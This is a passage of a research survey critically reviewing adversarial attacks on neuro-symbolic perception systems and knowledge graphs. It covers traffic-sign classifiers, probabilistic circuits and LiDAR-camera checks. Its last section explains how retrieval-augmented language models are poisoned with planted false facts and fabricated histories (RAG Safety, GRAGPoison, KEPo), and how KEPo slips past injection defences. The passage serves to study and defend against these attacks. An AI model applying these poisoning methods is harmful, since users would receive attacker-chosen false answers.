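With α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 5, the guarantee is 0.97. Much weaker helpers, with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, can reach 0.98 if there are 50 of each kind. With only one of the stronger helpers of each kind, the guarantee is 0.51.

A second theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP is certain to beat its main model:

γ > √((4/(n + 1)) · ln(1/(1 − a)))

In this formula, a is the main model's average accuracy. γ is the main model's accuracy minus a half, plus the truth rates of one kind of helper, minus the false rates of the other kind, all divided by n + 1. The condition must hold whichever kind's truth rates are added, on both normal and attacked images.

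In the road-sign experiments, each type of sign had one permissive and one preventative rule. For a single yes-or-no question with n = 1 and a main model that is right half the time, γ would have to exceed 1.18, but it can never be more than 0.75. The theorem explains why many helpers should work, but the case for Gürel and colleagues' system depends on its test results.

### Results on road signs

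The experiment used twelve types of German road sign, with 14,880 images for training and 3,888 for testing. The system had a main model and eighteen helper models, of which seventeen were yes-or-no detectors and one read digits. A conventional program called GrabCut separated the sign from its background before the image went to the helpers. Some helpers then received only the pixels of the sign's border, and others only the outlines of the symbols inside it.

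The table gives percentage accuracy for an ordinary main network, alone and within KEMLP. For the bounded pixel changes, the attacker ran 1,000 steps of PGD. The fog, snow, compression, texture and distortion attacks used gradients to find harmful versions of these effects. Their figures are for the stronger of two settings. The last three rows cover ordinary image damage that no attacker optimised.

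| Test | Main network alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |
| Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Pixel changes up to 16/255 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| Pixel changes up to 32/255 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial fog | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Adversarial snow | 24.5 | 53.2 |
| Adversarial JPEG compression | 27.0 | 63.4 |
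| Adversarial Gabor texture | 32.4 | 65.2 |
| Adversarial elastic distortion | 24.3 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Changed contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 |
| Changed brightness | 85.5 | 89.6 |

The improvement is much broader than adversarial training usually gives. The sticker result comes from only 40 American stop signs, and the stickers were added digitally. Gains were smaller when the main network was already robust. After adversarial training with changes of 8/255, the main network alone was 71.8 per cent accurate against attacks of that size, and KEMLP raised this to 81.6 per cent.

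In all the gradient attacks in the table, the attacker knew the main network completely but ignored the helpers and the rules. Gürel and colleagues point out that GrabCut could still extract the correct border from the attacked images. That explains the gains, but the images had been altered to fool the main network, not GrabCut.

The researchers tested one attack on the whole KEMLP system. They trained a single network to imitate KEMLP's answers, attacked that network, and tested the resulting images on KEMLP. With changes of 8/255, KEMLP had 76.2 per cent accuracy, higher than the 71.8 per cent in the attack on the main network alone. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different weights. Still, the best attack on a whole system should do at least as much harm as an attack on one part, so the imitation was probably a poor guide to KEMLP's weaknesses.

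Gürel and colleagues did not attack KEMLP directly because some of its parts have no gradient. An adaptive attack could approximate those parts with smooth functions, as Athalye and colleagues did. Such an attack would also challenge the theory, since a change designed to fool all the models at once would make their errors dependent.

The choice of weights may also make the results look better than they would be in practice. The researchers tried eleven values for the share of flipped answers and reported the best for each group of tests, but a real defender must choose a value before knowing the attack. They also found broad gains with the share fixed at one half, so this choice does not explain the whole effect. The experiments show that helpers can correct many of a main model's errors when the attacker does not target the helpers. How much harder they make an attack that does target them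 is still unknown.

### How many detectors must the attacker fool?

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, come closer to testing this. Their system first predicts attributes such as colour and shape, then classifies the image using a probabilistic circuit, a learned model of which attributes go with which class. They prove that, if the attributes are independent given the image, an attack on the image cannot change the final probabilities by more than the sum of its changes to the attributes' probabilities.

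Chen and Zhao also propose a more robust way to combine the two parts, which works like an error-correcting code. For example, a system may have to distinguish only two sets of three digits, 0-0-0 and 2-2-2. If an attacker changes one digit and the network reads 2-0-0, the system can still choose 0-0-0 because it is the closer match. To get the other answer, the attacker has to change at least two digits. In general, if the valid combinations for different classes differ in at least d attributes, the system can tolerate ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. Chen and Zhao call this number the radius.

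This protection disappears if every set of digits is valid. The sets 0-0-0 and 0-0-1 have different sums but differ in only one place, so d is 1 and the radius is 0. Chen and Zhao therefore restricted their datasets to combinations that were far enough apart. In a task with sums of five digits, d was 5 and the radius was 2.

The attacker knew the attribute networks and used PGD to make one or more attributes wrong. When the attacker targeted one of the five digits with changes of up to 0.11 per pixel, the network almost never read that digit correctly. The original system's accuracy on the sums fell below 40 per cent, while the robust version's stayed above 80 per cent. The robust version was still clearly better when the attack targeted two digits, but its advantage tended to shrink once the number of targets exceeded the radius.

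On traffic signs, the robust version did no better than the original, and both lost their advantage over simpler systems as the allowed changes grew. When changes were limited to a radius of 1, attacking only one attribute made the others fail too, which Chen and Zhao call attack propagation. In their data, for example, diamond-shaped signs were always white, so a network could learn to use the shape as evidence for the colour, and an attack on one would then disturb the other. When they trained the networks on attacked examples, the other attributes were affected much less and accuracy under attack improved.

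These attacks could reach every detector, and in the digit tasks some targeted all the digits at once. But they were designed only to make the attributes wrong, and didn't use the rules to choose wrong values that would change the answer. An attacker who knew the valid combinations could aim for the nearest one that belongs to another class. The results support the argument from consistency when several attributes separate the classes and the detectors fail separately. They also show that an attacker may have to fool fewer detectors than one would expect from the rules.

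### Rules used only in training

*NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) turns the rules into a training penalty. Its network classifies all 43 types of traffic sign in a German dataset and also predicts attributes such as shape, colour and icon. The penalty applies when the network is confident about a class but not about the attributes that go with it.

For example, suppose the network gives a stop sign a probability of 0.9, but gives its correct shape, colour and icon probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With all weights set to 1, the penalty formula multiplies these three to get 0.36 and divides by the stop sign's 0.9, so the rule is satisfied to a degree of 0.4. The penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the product is at least the probability of the class, there is essentially no penalty. A second penalty discourages confident mistakes between classes with different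 attributes.

They tested two attacks with a budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + (8/255) · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

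PGD, with its many smaller steps, usually finds stronger attacks within the same limit. The table shows percentage accuracy after different kinds of training.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Rules only | 97.90 | 38.30 | 19.90 |
| FGSM examples | 96.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| FGSM examples and rules | 98.20 | 63.10 | 42.68 |
| PGD examples | 4.5 | 43.6 | 38.65 |
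| PGD examples and rules | 98.5 | 65.75 | 56.00 |

Rules alone made the network slightly better against FGSM and worse against PGD. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that symbolic logic is not enough by itself but complements adversarial training. They emphasise gains of about 18 points under FGSM for the network trained on FGSM examples, and 17 points under PGD for the one trained on PGD examples.

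The second gain rests on a faulty comparison, because training had failed for the network that used PGD examples without rules. It classified only 4.5 per cent of normal images correctly, and adding normal images to its training raised this only to 7 per cent. The network trained on FGSM examples is a more useful comparison, and the rules improved its accuracy under PGD by 7.7 points.

The attacker in these tests could calculate gradients through the network, but the paper does not give the number of PGD steps or report an attack on the attribute predictions. An attacker only has to change the predicted class, as with other networks trained with a penalty. All the predictions come from the same 512 numbers inside the network, so one perturbation could affect them all at once. The improvement suggests that rules can help adversarial training produce a better network, but it is not evidence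 that an attacker has to fool several detectors.

### Checking one sensor against another

Consistency checks should work best when the detectors use different physical evidence. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) applies this idea to vehicles with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. LiDAR networks recognise the same pattern of points wherever it appears. This makes them accurate, but it also means they still classify a vehicle as real after an attacker has moved it.

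Their example is the frustum attack, in which an attacker who can alter the LiDAR detections moves a detected vehicle along the camera's line of sight, so that its outline still matches the vehicle in the image. Many systems combine the two sensors by checking how well their outlines of an object overlap. Hallyburton and Pajic found that an attacker could move an object more than 40 metres while keeping the overlap above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

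Another proposed check compares the relations between objects. A vision-language model describes the camera image as a scene graph, a list of statements such as "the van is in front of the truck". Geometric rules produce a similar graph from the LiDAR positions. In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the two graphs agreed before the attack. After the attacker moved the van further away, the graphs disagreed about the van and the truck, even though the outlines still matched.

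The full proposal also checks each sensor's graph against physical and commonsense knowledge before comparing it with the other sensor's. Such a check might reject a lorry that appears to hover above the road. The case study tested only the comparison between sensors and left the knowledge-graph check for future work. Hallyburton and Pajic present it as an early feasibility study, describing one scene in detail and giving no overall detection or false-alarm rates. They warn that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions.

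The attacker controlled the LiDAR detections but could not alter the camera image, and designed the attack to pass the overlap check, not the graph comparison. The scene shows that an intact sensor can expose an attack on another sensor when the graphs contain the right relation. An attacker who knew the relations could move the van a shorter distance. If the van were 20 metres away and the truck 60, moving the van to 50 metres would leave it in front of the truck. The car would still misjudge the van's distance by 30 metres, and the comparison would catch this only if another relation, such as "near" or "far", had changed.

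## The case that reasoning passes on the errors of perception

A consistency check works only if the attack left some of the evidence intact. Otherwise the symbolic program reasons correctly from false concepts to false conclusions. Some researchers therefore expect explicit rules to pass on the network's errors. In some designs the rules can also spread an error to parts of the output that nobody attacked.

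The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) describes symbolic components as fragile in practice when the visual input is noisy or uncertain. It mentions a video question-answering system that scored 74.1 per cent on questions about what happens next, but only 42.2 per cent on questions about what would have happened under different conditions. That gap is between two kinds of question, not between clear and noisy videos, so it does little to support the claim about noise. The backdoor experiments by Corallo and colleagues are better evidence, because the trigger still worked when the rules allowed the attacker's chosen output.

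### Exact rules and misread digits

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) combined a vision-language model, which reads the objects in an image, with a circuit that applies the rules exactly. They tested it on three tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. When the test images contained more objects than the training images, the system was more accurate than models trained to give the answer directly. It also beat two systems that left the reasoning to a language model or to code written by one.

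The circuit prevents reasoning mistakes but cannot correct a misread digit. In the task with 0s and 1s, a single misread digit always reverses the answer. If the model reads each digit correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the answer is right 97 per cent of the time with three digits and 93 per cent with seven. The rule about shapes and colours passes on fewer errors. For example, if a picture contains a red square and a blue square, the answer is "no" whatever colour the model assigns to the circles. The researchers did not attack the images, but an attacker who did would benefit from the same differences between rules.

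### Two digits that must add up to five

Teso considers systems that impose a rule on several concepts at once. In his example, a network reads two images, z₁ on the left and z₂ on the right. Each shows a digit from 1 to 4, and the system knows that the two digits x₁ and x₂ add up to 5. It gives each pair of digits this probability:

P(x₁, x₂ | z₁, z₂) = p(x₁ | z₁) · p(x₂ | z₂) · 1[x₁ + x₂ = 5] / Z

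Z is the total probability of all pairs that satisfy the rule, so dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1. The system outputs the most probable of these pairs. The rule can therefore change the digits the network read, unlike a program that adds a known number to a digit and leaves the network's reading as it was.

The left image shows a 1 and the right image a 4. For the left image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 2. The right image is almost illegible, and the network assigns each digit a probability of about a quarter, with 4 slightly ahead. The system outputs 1 and 4 with probability 0.9. Without the rule, that probability would have been only 0.23, so the rule has made the system more confident in a correct answer.

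An attacker then alters the left image so that the network assigns a probability of 0.1 to a 1 and 0.9 to a 2. Without the rule, the system would output 2 and 4, with one digit wrong. Because the rule requires the digits to add up to 5, the system instead outputs 2 and 3, again with probability 0.9. Both digits are wrong, although the attacker changed only the left image and the rule is true.

The example depends on the right image being of poor quality. Suppose the network had instead given that image a probability of 0.91 of being a 4 and 0.03 of being each other digit. The pair 1 and 4 would then score 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.091, and the pair 2 and 3 would score 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. The system would output the correct pair with probability 0.77, and the rule would have corrected the attacked digit.

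Teso calls the work preliminary and reports no experiments. He argues that designers have to make every network in such a system robust, because an error in any of them can spread. An attacker might still fool a robust network by luck, so the probabilities that connect the concepts need to limit the damage too. He adds that attackers who know the rules might use them to find the smallest attack that changes a particular concept.

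### When the same rule protects and when it spreads the error

In the rule "A implies B", A is "this is a stop sign" and B is "this sign has eight sides". The rule can expose a false stop sign if the shape detector clearly detects a circle. Suppose instead that the round speed limit sign is in fog, and the shape detector gives B a probability of 0.2. The other network gives A a probability of 0.3, which the attack raises to 0.9 without affecting the shape detector.

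| Combination | A at 0.3, before the rule | A at 0.3, after the rule | A at 0.9, before the rule | A at 0.9, after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| A without B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| B without A | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Under the rule, the two rows that contain B add up to about 0.26 before the attack and about 0.71 after it. The system now wrongly accepts the shape as an octagon, though the evidence about the shape has not changed. Any other rule that uses the shape will start from that error.

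The rule multiplies the odds of A by B's probability, here 0.2, and divides the odds of B by 1 minus A's probability, here 0.1. The probability of A, a stop sign, therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.64, while the probability of B, an octagon, rises from 0.2 to 0.71. A tester who looked only at A would conclude that the rule had weakened the attack, and one who looked only at B would conclude that it had spread the error.

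Whether the system accepts the false conclusions depends on how strong the evidence against B is. With A at 0.9, the stop sign is more likely than not only if the shape detector gives B more than 0.11, and the octagon only if it gives B more than 0.09. On a clear picture, where the detector gives B 0.01, the system rejects both. But if the attacker can raise A to 0.99, both thresholds fall to about 0.01. The rule therefore protects least when the unattacked evidence is weak, so an attacker could wait for conditions such as fog that make the shape harder to detect.

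### Different measurements, different conclusions

Experiments on trained systems have also disagreed, partly because researchers measured different outputs. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied concept bottleneck models, in which a network predicts named concepts and a simple final step, usually a weighted sum, uses them to choose the class. They describe one earlier study that found these models' final classes more robust than those of ordinary classifiers and another that found their concepts easy to disturb, and they argue that the two results are compatible.

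One study compared a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier built on the same pretrained network. An image generator made small, smooth changes to each picture or switched randomly chosen concepts on or off. For pictures of birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength tested. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference for switching five of the fifteen concepts was still statistically significant. On an easier dataset with ten classes, both models almost never changed their answers.

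Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept layer changes where a model is sensitive but does not by itself make the model robust. Their bird result is weak evidence that concepts make errors worse. The changes were random rather than found by an attacker's search, and a bird with five altered features may really look like another species, so a new answer is not necessarily a mistake.

### Neural probabilistic circuits

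A large weight in a weighted sum can turn a small change in a concept into a large change in the answer. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents how often each class occurs with each combination of attributes. Designers can learn the circuit from data or build it from rules, such as "a red circle with a slash means no entry", and weight each rule by how often it applies in the data.

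A neural network first gives a probability for every value of every attribute, such as red, blue or white for colour. The system then computes the probability of class y for image x:

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | a) · Π_k P(a_k | x)

The sum covers every combination a of attribute values, and the product multiplies the network's probabilities for the K individual attributes. The formula assumes that the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class, and that they are independent of one another given the image.

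On German traffic signs, the circuit built from rules was 99.94 per cent accurate, the same as an ordinary network. On photographs of fifty kinds of animal, the ordinary network reached 93.4 per cent, the circuit learned from data 87.3, and the circuit built from rules 68.5. The attributes in that task were probably not enough to identify every animal.

### A limit on what an attack can change

Chen and Zhao measure an attack's effect by total variation distance, written d below. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and no event's probability can change by more than this distance. Their theorem says:

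E[max d(P(Y | x), P(Y | x′))] ≤ Σ_k E[max d(P(A_k | x), P(A_k | x′))]

Here x′ is any altered image within the attacker's budget, "max" means the worst such image, and E is the average over normal images. For example, suppose the worst attack on a stop sign can lower the probability of an octagon from 0.95 to 0.65 and raise that of a circle by the same amount, which is a distance of 0.30. If the distance for the worst change to the colour is 0.10, no attack within the budget can lower the probability of "stop sign" by more than 0.40.

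The proof starts from the formula for P(y | x). The attack changes the attribute probabilities but not P(y | a), because the circuit never receives the image. To get the change in a class's probability, the proof therefore multiplies P(y | a) by the change in each attribute combination's probability and sums the results. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so the proof can treat each combination separately.

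The next step is to add up these limits over all classes. For any one combination, the values of P(y | a) add up to 1, so the circuit disappears from the sum, leaving only the distance between the two sets of probabilities for whole combinations. Since each of these probabilities is a product, one can replace the normal attribute probabilities with the attacked probabilities one attribute at a time, and each replacement adds at most that attribute's own distance. Taking the worst image for each attribute and averaging over all images gives the theorem.

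Chen and Zhao conclude that the system's robustness depends only on the attribute network. But Chen, Yu and colleagues proved a limit on ordinary errors that also includes twice the circuit's own error. A badly learned circuit can give wrong answers without making them easier for an attacker to change.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. The theorem establishes that a circuit of this kind cannot amplify the changes it receives, but this is only an upper limit. The circuit still affects how much of the change reaches the answer, just as multiplying by 0 hides every misread digit. The limit is also of little use against a strong attack. If the network assigns a probability of 1 to the right digit before the attack and to a wrong one afterwards, the distance is 1, and the theorem allows the answer to change completely.

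### Counting near misses

To stop more of these errors, Chen and Zhao changed how the system combines the attributes. Their robust version groups each class's valid combinations with the invalid ones close to them. An invalid combination is close if the number of attributes in which it differs from a valid one is within the radius, which is the number of errors that the spacing between classes can tolerate. The system adds up the group's probability and applies the circuit's output for the valid combinations in it. A blue circle with a slash, which is not a real sign, then counts as a misread no-entry sign.

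In the example where only 0-0-0 and 2-2-2 are valid, suppose an attacker makes the network assign the first digit a 0.95 probability of being a 2 and a 0.05 probability of being a 0. The network still assigns each of the other two digits a 0.95 probability of being a 0. The probability that at least two digits are 0 is then 0.91, so the robust version assigns 0.91 to the class of 0-0-0.

The table shows percentage accuracy without an attack on the four datasets.

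| Dataset | Attributes | Classes | Radius | Original version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of three digits | 3 | 10 | 1 | 99.32 | 99.37 |
| Sums of five digits | 5 | 7 | 2 | 99.40 | 99.51 |
| Synthetic faces | 8 | 10 | 1 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 4 | 1 | 99.57 | 99.49 |

The only loss was 0.08 points on traffic signs, but the choice of tasks hides a more serious limitation. In the three-digit task, only ten of the 1,000 possible combinations appeared. In the full collection of traffic signs, some signs differ in a single attribute, which makes the radius 0. Chen and Zhao therefore merged the signs into four broad groups. This put all eight speed limits in one class, so a car using the system could not tell a limit of 30 from one of 120.

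The robust version did clearly better on the digits. Its accuracy was up to 45 per cent higher than the best alternative's when PGD targeted one of three digits, and 37 per cent higher when it targeted two of five. It also did better when the attack was limited by the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. At the largest such limit in the five-digit task, its accuracy stayed above 80 per cent, while the original's fell below 60. On faces, the two versions performed about equally well.

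Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification, the robust version's accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent on the digits and faces. Each search had only ten steps, though, so accuracy may have stayed high mainly because the attack was weak.

Chen and Zhao then varied how many errors the five-digit system would tolerate. It resisted attacks best when the tolerance matched the true radius of 2. When they set the tolerance to 5, every group contained every combination, so the system's output no longer depended on the image and no attack could change it. Its accuracy was 29.9 per cent with or without an attack.

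The mathematical comparison of the two versions is less convincing than these tests. It assumes a network with enough random noise that no allowed attack can change an attribute's average probability by more than a factor of e^ε. With K attributes, the limit on the change in the robust version's output is e^(Kε) − 1. For three digits, the limit for the original version is 500 times as large. The experiment on this idea used ε = 0.5, which puts even the robust version's limit at about 3.5. The change in output is measured as a total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1, so neither limit ruled out any possible change.

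### Which other designs the theorem covers

The proof assumes little about the circuit except that it does not receive the image and that its class probabilities add up to 1 for every combination of concepts. A logic program that derives exactly one answer from each combination also meets these conditions, with probabilities of 0 and 1. The theorem therefore extends to DeepProbLog's addition of a known number, as long as the attacker cannot change the number or the program. The theorem holds even if the concepts are not truly independent, because it is about the probabilities the system computes, and the system computes them by multiplying the concept probabilities either way.

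The theorem is of little use for systems that choose the most likely concept before they reason. If an attack lowers the probability of a 5 from 0.51 to 0.49 and a 7 overtakes it, the program receives a different digit and gives a different answer. The theorem also does not cover networks that use rules only as a training penalty, because these networks can answer without using the concepts.

This argument fails for the systems Teso describes. They divide by Z, which depends on the image, and this can amplify a small change. Suppose the rule is "A implies B" and a shape detector gives B a probability of 0.01. If a network's probability for A rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the probability of B after applying the rule rises from 0.50 to 0.91. Chen and Zhao's robust version also rescales its scores, and its guarantee depends on relative changes in each group's probability.

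*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002), whose analysis Teso recommends, gives an even more extreme case. Two yes-or-no facts must agree, but a system separately estimates the probability of "yes" as a tiny number ε for the first and 1 − ε for the second. Applying the rule makes the probability that both are "yes" 0.5. Lowering the first estimate from ε to exactly 0, while leaving the second unchanged, changes that probability to 0, however small ε was.

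They also prove a limit that does hold when a system imposes a rule in this way. If one yes-or-no probability changes, the log-odds of any conclusion change by no more than the log-odds of that probability do. In the foggy example, the attack moved A's log-odds by 3.0 and B's by 1.9. If an attack changes several probabilities, the total limit is the sum of the individual limits. This may not restrict an attacker much against a network, since pushing one concept from 0.001 to 0.999 moves its log-odds by 13.8. Teso suggests using this kind of analysis in adversarial training, so that the network learns to keep competing conclusions far apart, but warns that the calculations would probably take a lot of computation for complex models.

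## Attacks on stored facts and rules

Chen and Zhao's theorem limits what an attacker can achieve by altering an image, but it does not cover an attacker who edits the facts or rules that the system treats as known. Researchers who study these attacks regard this explicit knowledge as a separate target that is often easy to reach. For example, users can edit Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and services that track computer attacks have to quickly take in new reports from open sources.

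### How one false fact changes an answer

Knowledge graph reasoning means answering a question by following several links in a knowledge graph, such as "Mirai targets BusyBox". Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, describe a security analyst who finds signs of an attack and asks the graph how to stop it. In a simplified version of their example, the graph covers two malicious programs that infect devices running BusyBox, a set of basic software tools:

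| Malware | Targets | Launches | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | BusyBox | DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic | Reset the passwords |
| BrickerBot | BusyBox | PDoS attacks, which permanently damage a device | Reinstall the firmware |

The analyst asks how to stop malware that targets BusyBox and launches PDoS attacks. The program finds two entities that target BusyBox and one that launches PDoS attacks. Only BrickerBot meets both conditions, so the program follows the last link, from BrickerBot to the answer "reinstall the firmware".

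If an attacker adds one false fact, that Mirai launches PDoS attacks, both programs meet the conditions and the analyst gets both remedies. The right answer is still included, because adding a fact to a graph cannot remove an answer to this kind of query.

The attacker can also influence the query. BrickerBot's author could make the malware launch a DDoS attack as well, so that the analyst adds this condition to the query. In the original graph, no malware meets all three conditions, so the program finds no answer. If the attacker also adds the false fact, Mirai is the only match. The program then gives a single answer, resetting the passwords, which does not stop BrickerBot.

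### The ROAR attacks

Xi and colleagues tested both methods under the name ROAR, short for Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations. The systems they attacked learn a location for each entity in a 300-dimensional space instead of matching facts exactly, because real graphs have many gaps and exact search becomes very slow for large queries. Neural networks then learn to follow a relation from one location to another and to combine several conditions. To answer a question, the system ranks entities by how close they are to the resulting location. A false fact can therefore push the right answer down the list, which could not happen with exact search.

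The attacker wanted either a chosen answer to every question containing a certain pattern or any wrong answer to the selected questions. Xi and colleagues call the first kind of attack a backdoor, though its trigger is in the question, while in the training-data backdoors of Corallo and colleagues it is in an image. In the medical system, the pattern was a sore throat, and the chosen answers were "cold" as the diagnosis and "throat lozenges" as the treatment. In the security system, the pattern was a vulnerability in Google Chrome, and the chosen remedy was to download a new release.

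The attacker had a copy of half the graph's facts in the medical case and 70 per cent in the security case. They knew the general type of model, but not its exact design, its training data or the questions users would ask. By default, they could add up to 100 facts to the graph and two misleading conditions to a question.

A fact is either in the graph or not, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually by following a gradient. ROAR gets around this by training its own version of the system on the partial graph and moving the locations of the entities near the trigger to reduce this loss:

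L = average distance from the answers to triggered questions to the chosen answer + λ × average distance from the answers to other questions to their correct answers

The second term keeps other answers intact, and λ sets its weight. ROAR then looks for facts that would produce roughly these locations. It scores each candidate by applying the relation to the first entity and measuring how close the result is to the second. A candidate must also be plausible, which means the graph already has the candidate's relation between entities of the same two categories. ROAR adds the highest-scoring facts to the graph.

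ROAR alters a question by working backwards from the chosen answer. If that answer is to reset the passwords, ROAR might find another malicious program with the same remedy and add one of its attack methods to the question. The combined version alternates between choosing facts and conditions.

The security graph contained 996,000 facts, and the medical graph 5.6 million. The table shows the percentage of attacked questions for which the system's first five answers included the given answer.

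| Question | Answer counted | No attack | False facts | Altered question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Attacker's | 5 | 55 | 63 | 71 |
| Remedy | Attacker's | 4 | 59 | 70 | 72 |
| Diagnosis | Attacker's | 2 | 37 | 42 | 52 |
| Treatment | Attacker's | 10 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| Vulnerability | Correct | 98 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| Remedy | Correct | 91 | 61 | 11 | 6 |
| Diagnosis | Correct | 66 | 44 | 19 | 1 |
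| Treatment | Correct | 78 | 68 | 60 | 45 |

In Xi and colleagues' headline success rate of 97 per cent, success means that throat lozenges were among the first five suggestions, not necessarily the first. Reaching that rate required control over both the graph and the question. In every row, altering the question worked better than adding facts, probably because the attacker could fit the misleading conditions to each question. Much of ROAR's success therefore came from false evidence about the case at hand and did not depend on corrupting stored knowledge.

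The attacks were hard to notice from answers to unrelated questions, because the share of those questions with a correct answer in the first five fell by at most 3 points in the medical and security tests. Success dropped sharply when the attacker's partial copy contained less than about half of the security graph or 30 per cent of the medical one. Assuming the wrong type of model also weakened the combined attack, which then raised the share for throat lozenges by 59 points instead of 87.

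Xi and colleagues tried two defences. The first removed the facts that fitted worst with the learned locations. Removing 30 per cent of all facts weakened the attacks, but it also cut correct answers to unrelated vulnerability questions from 100 to 72 per cent. In the security graph, this defence would delete about 300,000 facts to remove at most 100 false ones. The filter used the same kind of score that ROAR uses to select its false facts, so it was poorly suited to detecting them.

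The second defence was to train the system on altered questions paired with their correct answers. This reduced how often an attacker got the specific answer they wanted, but helped much less when any wrong answer would do. It could not stop an attacker who only added facts.

### Graphs that language models consult

Many language models now look up information before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some search an existing knowledge graph, and others search a graph that a language model has built from documents. These graph-based systems are neuro-symbolic only in the broad sense, because the graph stores facts explicitly but the language model draws the conclusion.

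Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, attacked four systems that use an existing graph. The attacker did not know the correct answers and could add at most 20 facts per question, using only entities and relations already in the graph. GPT-4 generated five plausible wrong answers to each question, and another model generated a chain of relations that might lead to an answer. The attacker then added facts so that this chain led to the wrong answers. For a question about the language of the country where Michelle Bachelet held a government post, one of the added facts gave her German nationality.

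The table shows percentages before and after the attack for 1,628 questions, each with a set of about 4,200 relevant facts on average.

| System | At least one correct answer | First answer correct | Exactly the correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 85.9 → 75.6 | 79.6 → 48.5 | 45.8 → 8.9 |
| GCR | 89.8 → 85.8 | 78.5 → 69.1 | 44.3 → 34.5 |
| G-retriever | 72.4 → 67.4 | 64.5 → 59.6 | 31.9 → 25.9 |
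| SubgraphRAG | 80.3 → 76.0 | 76.7 → 66.2 | 51.3 → 27.5 |

The attack looks most damaging in the last column, where one extra wrong answer is enough to make a whole list count as wrong. The systems' answers usually still included a correct one, as expected when the attacker can only add facts. On the Bachelet question, RoG answered "Spanish" before the attack and "Italian, German, French, Spanish" after it. RoG may have done worst partly because the attacker used RoG's own published model to suggest the chains of relations.

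In tests on RoG and SubgraphRAG, the search step retrieved at least one false fact for over 90 per cent of the questions. The language model did not always use it. On a harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG gave a false answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved a false fact. Zhao and colleagues tried six language models with RoG's search results. The one trained specifically on knowledge graphs was the most accurate before the attack and lost the most points during it.

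An attacker who cannot edit the graph may be able to add documents to the collection it is built from. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tests PoisonedRAG, an older attack that places a wrong answer next to the expected question. On one dataset, 88 per cent of the attacked questions were answered wrongly with ordinary text search, but 58 per cent with GraphRAG, which builds a graph first. The model that builds the graph may leave out the false statement or correct it using other text, and a newly invented entity has few links, so the search ranks it low.

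GRAGPoison attacks a fact that several questions share. For example, questions about how to detect the malware Stuxnet and how to stop it both depend on the technique Stuxnet uses. The attacker adds text stating that Stuxnet replaced that technique with another on a certain date, and text linking the new technique to other entities. GraphRAG then gave the attacker's chosen answer to between 74 and 95 per cent of questions, depending on the dataset. Leaving out the claim about dates lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points on average, more than leaving out any other part of the false story.

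Adding false text to a graph cannot delete the true fact, but a claim that the fact is out of date can lead the language model to ignore it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *KEPo* by writing a false history that starts before the true fact and ends with the false one. They compared the attacks on three datasets, and the table shows the average percentage of answers that supported the attacker's choice. Local search looks up individual entities, while global search uses summaries of whole regions of the graph.

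| Attack | Ordinary text search | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8 | 40.1 | 10.7 |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5 | 53.8 | 10.7 |
| KEPo | 79.8 | 72.2 | 31.7 |

GRAGPoison did much worse here than in its designers' own tests, mainly because of the datasets. With local search, its success rate was 80 per cent on the dataset the two studies share, but only 29 per cent on a new medical one. The graph reduced the success of all three attacks, though KEPo recovered most of the loss in local search. Three standard defences lowered KEPo's success rate by less than one percentage point. Two of them were designed to catch or override hidden commands to the model, but KEPo's text reads like an ordinary report.

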